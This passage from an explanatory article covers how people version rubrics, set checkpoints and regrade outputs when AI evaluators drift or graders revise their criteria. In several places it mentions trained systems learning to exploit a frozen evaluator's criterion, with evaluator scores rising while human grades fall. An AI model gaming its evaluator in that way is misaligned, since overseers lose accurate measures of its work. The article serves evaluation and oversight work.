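If four outputs first score 2, 4, 6 and 8 and later score 3, 5, 7 and 9, the correlation is 1 and the drift is 0, so the measure does not detect a grader becoming uniformly more lenient. If the later scores are instead 4, 2, 8 and 6, the correlation is 0.6 and the drift is 0.4.

With human graders, a drift of 0.4 may only reflect inconsistency. The scientists in the two-wave study had a test–retest reliability of 0.586, which would give a drift of about 0.4 even if their criteria had not changed. A team would need to know how much its graders' scores vary over a day or two before interpreting a change over a month.

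The measure can detect a change in the evaluator, but not the other two problems. A frozen evaluator will give old outputs about the same scores as before, even if the system has since learned to exploit a criterion. To notice this, people have to grade some of the system's newest outputs themselves and compare their grades with the evaluator's. Shan and Shao describe their measure as a proposal that researchers still need to validate.

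### When a person changes their mind

Each of these systems keeps something outside the rubric fixed: the anchor set for Iacob and colleagues, the benchmark's scoring for RuHarness, and Lean for the proof agent. The rubric changes because the system has developed new weaknesses or because another evaluator matches the fixed standard better. No one decides that the standard itself was wrong after grading a batch of outputs.

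If graders would now mark some items in the anchor set differently, the anchor set is out of date. Suppose a company's graders marked an anchor set of 100 lists of entities under the rule that every entity must be a proper noun. They failed 15 lists in which most of the entities were proper nouns, and they would now pass those lists.

| Evaluator | Accuracy on the old grades | Accuracy on the revised grades |
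|---|---|---|
| Requires all proper nouns | 100% | 85% |
| Requires mostly proper nouns | 85% | 100% |

As long as the company keeps the old grades, its system will reject the graders' preferred evaluator at every checkpoint. The bound on lost accuracy will still hold, but that accuracy will be measured against the wrong standard. Adding more anchor items with old grades would only increase the statistical confidence in that choice.

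Iacob and colleagues come closest to this situation when they deliberately change what they ask of a reviewer. The comparison system's reviewer had accepted AI-written papers 1.42 to 1.91 times as often as human ones. In their own system, they therefore rewarded later reviewers for rejecting the AI-written papers that each displaced reviewer had accepted. The resulting reviewer accepted both kinds at similar rates, although its accuracy on human-written papers was 80%, compared with 84% for the version it replaced. They treated the AI-written papers as bad examples because an earlier reviewer had accepted them, and nobody read the papers to see whether they deserved rejection.

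When the objective changes between two epochs, the bound needs another term:

Q₂(new) ≥ Q₁(old) − 2η − δ

Q₁ is accuracy under the old objective, Q₂ is accuracy under the new one, and δ is the most that changing the objective can alter any evaluator's score. Regrading 15 of 100 equally weighted anchor items makes δ at most 0.15. With η = 0.03, the guarantee allows a fall of up to 0.21, which is too loose to be very useful. If the company rescores the old evaluator against the revised grades and compares both evaluators on those, the original bound of 2η applies again. This rescoring is needed only once per revision.

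The company can't calculate whether the graders' new standard is better. It can check an evaluator against the grades in the anchor set, but it has nothing similar to check the graders themselves against. The best available evidence is whether they can justify the change and still want it later, when they are looking at other outputs.

### A schedule for human revision

Freezing, checkpoints and selective erasing can still help people who expect to change their minds. The proposed schedule below adapts them to human graders, but nobody has tested it as a whole.

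| Step | What people do | What they save |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot run | Run a copy of the system for a short time under a first list of criteria | The pilot's outputs |
| Inspection | Grade pilot outputs mixed with outputs from other systems, and revise the list | A grade for each criterion, with reasons |
| Versioned criteria | Number the list and record why each criterion is there | The wording, examples, weights and scoring rule |
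| Freeze | Lock the list and the evaluator until the next checkpoint | Every version of the system and a sample of its outputs |
| Checkpoint | Pause the run, read new outputs and decide whether to revise the list | Each proposed change, including those they reject |
| Regrade | Give new grades wherever the change could alter the old one, including in the anchor set | Scores under both versions of the list |
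| Repeated controls | Grade some old outputs again in every session, without knowing which they are | How many grades changed, and in which direction |

People should decide when the checkpoints will happen before the run starts. Otherwise they may be tempted to add one when the scores look bad or skip one when the scores look good. Spacing the checkpoints further apart as the run goes on keeps the regrading manageable. In a run of 800 steps, for example, they could come after steps 100, 200 and 400.

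The people managing the run should add an extra checkpoint if the evaluator's scores keep rising while human grades of the newest outputs fall. Without one, for example, the decline after about step 240 in the *Rubric Dropout* experiment would not have been addressed until step 400.

Some faults need action before the next checkpoint. If a system starts putting patients' names in its summaries, for example, people should stop the run immediately. They can treat the stop as an unplanned checkpoint, record the reason and go through the same steps. Adding a criterion without stopping the run would mix scores from two standards in the same epoch.

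The scoring rule needs a version number as much as the wording does. In one of Asgari and colleagues' tests, allowing a report to fail one check instead of none raised the share of correct reports that passed from 5.6% to 69.4%, with the same checks and answers. Anyone comparing the two figures without knowing the rule had changed would think the reports or the judge had changed.

At a checkpoint, any criterion that a model proposes should need a person's approval. A model might reasonably delete redundant checks without approval if the system then tests the shorter list on human-graded outputs. The model shouldn't delete or reword a criterion that people added after grading, since it may have no record of which outputs led them to add it.

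Repeated controls help people decide whether a proposed change is about the criterion or the grader. If most of the changed grades move in the same direction, they should look at the separate grades for each criterion before rewriting any of the criteria.

### How much needs regrading?

Revising one criterion usually affects only a small part of the grades. Suppose the company has saved 120 outputs and graded each on five criteria, for 600 grades in total. The graders then change "every entity is a proper noun" to "most entities are proper nouns". This invalidates at most the 120 grades on that criterion, and the other 480 remain valid.

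The grader can settle most of those 120 grades without rereading the outputs. Suppose 70 of the outputs contain only proper nouns, 20 contain none and 30 are mixed. The 70 that passed under "all" must also pass under "most", and the 20 with no proper nouns must still fail. Only the 30 mixed outputs need rereading, which is 5% of the original grading work.

This shortcut works only if the graders recorded more than pass or fail. Otherwise, they can't tell the mixed lists from those with no proper nouns, and they have to look at all 50 that failed. They also need to define "most" before they start. Two proper nouns out of three clearly qualifies, but they have to decide whether one out of two does.

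The outputs come from two versions of the system, 60 from each. Suppose the graders decide that one out of two is not enough.

| | Version 6 | Version 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Only proper nouns | 40 | 30 |
| Mixed | 6 | 24 |
| No proper nouns | 14 | 6 |
| Pass under "all" | 40 | 30 |
| Mixed outputs that pass under "most" | 4 | 20 |
| Pass under "most" | 44 | 50 |

On this criterion, version 6 wins under the old wording and version 7 wins under the new one. If the run had kept version 6 and deleted version 7, the company could discover this by regrading the outputs but could not go back to version 7. The company therefore needs to save rejected versions as well as their outputs. The run could then continue from version 7, if it also does well enough on the other four criteria.

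The company should report that version 7 is ten outputs behind under the old criterion and six ahead under the new one. It shouldn't add gains from the two epochs together. Someone who wants to know how much the system has improved since the start can score the first and latest versions under the current criteria.

Other revisions need different amounts of work. If people tighten a criterion, outputs that failed before will still fail, so only those that passed need regrading. If they reword it so that grades could go up or down, they have to regrade all 120 outputs. Adding a criterion leaves the existing grades valid but requires 120 new ones, while deleting one requires no new grades. Changing the weights only requires recalculating the weighted scores. If the graders also gave each output an overall grade, they should reconsider it for any output whose grade on a criterion has changed.

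These savings depend on the old grades being right. To check this, the graders could mix in 20 of the other 90 outputs as controls with the 30 they need to regrade, for a total of 50 grades instead of 120. If many of the controls' grades also change, the problem goes beyond the new wording, and the graders should go back over the whole batch before the next epoch.
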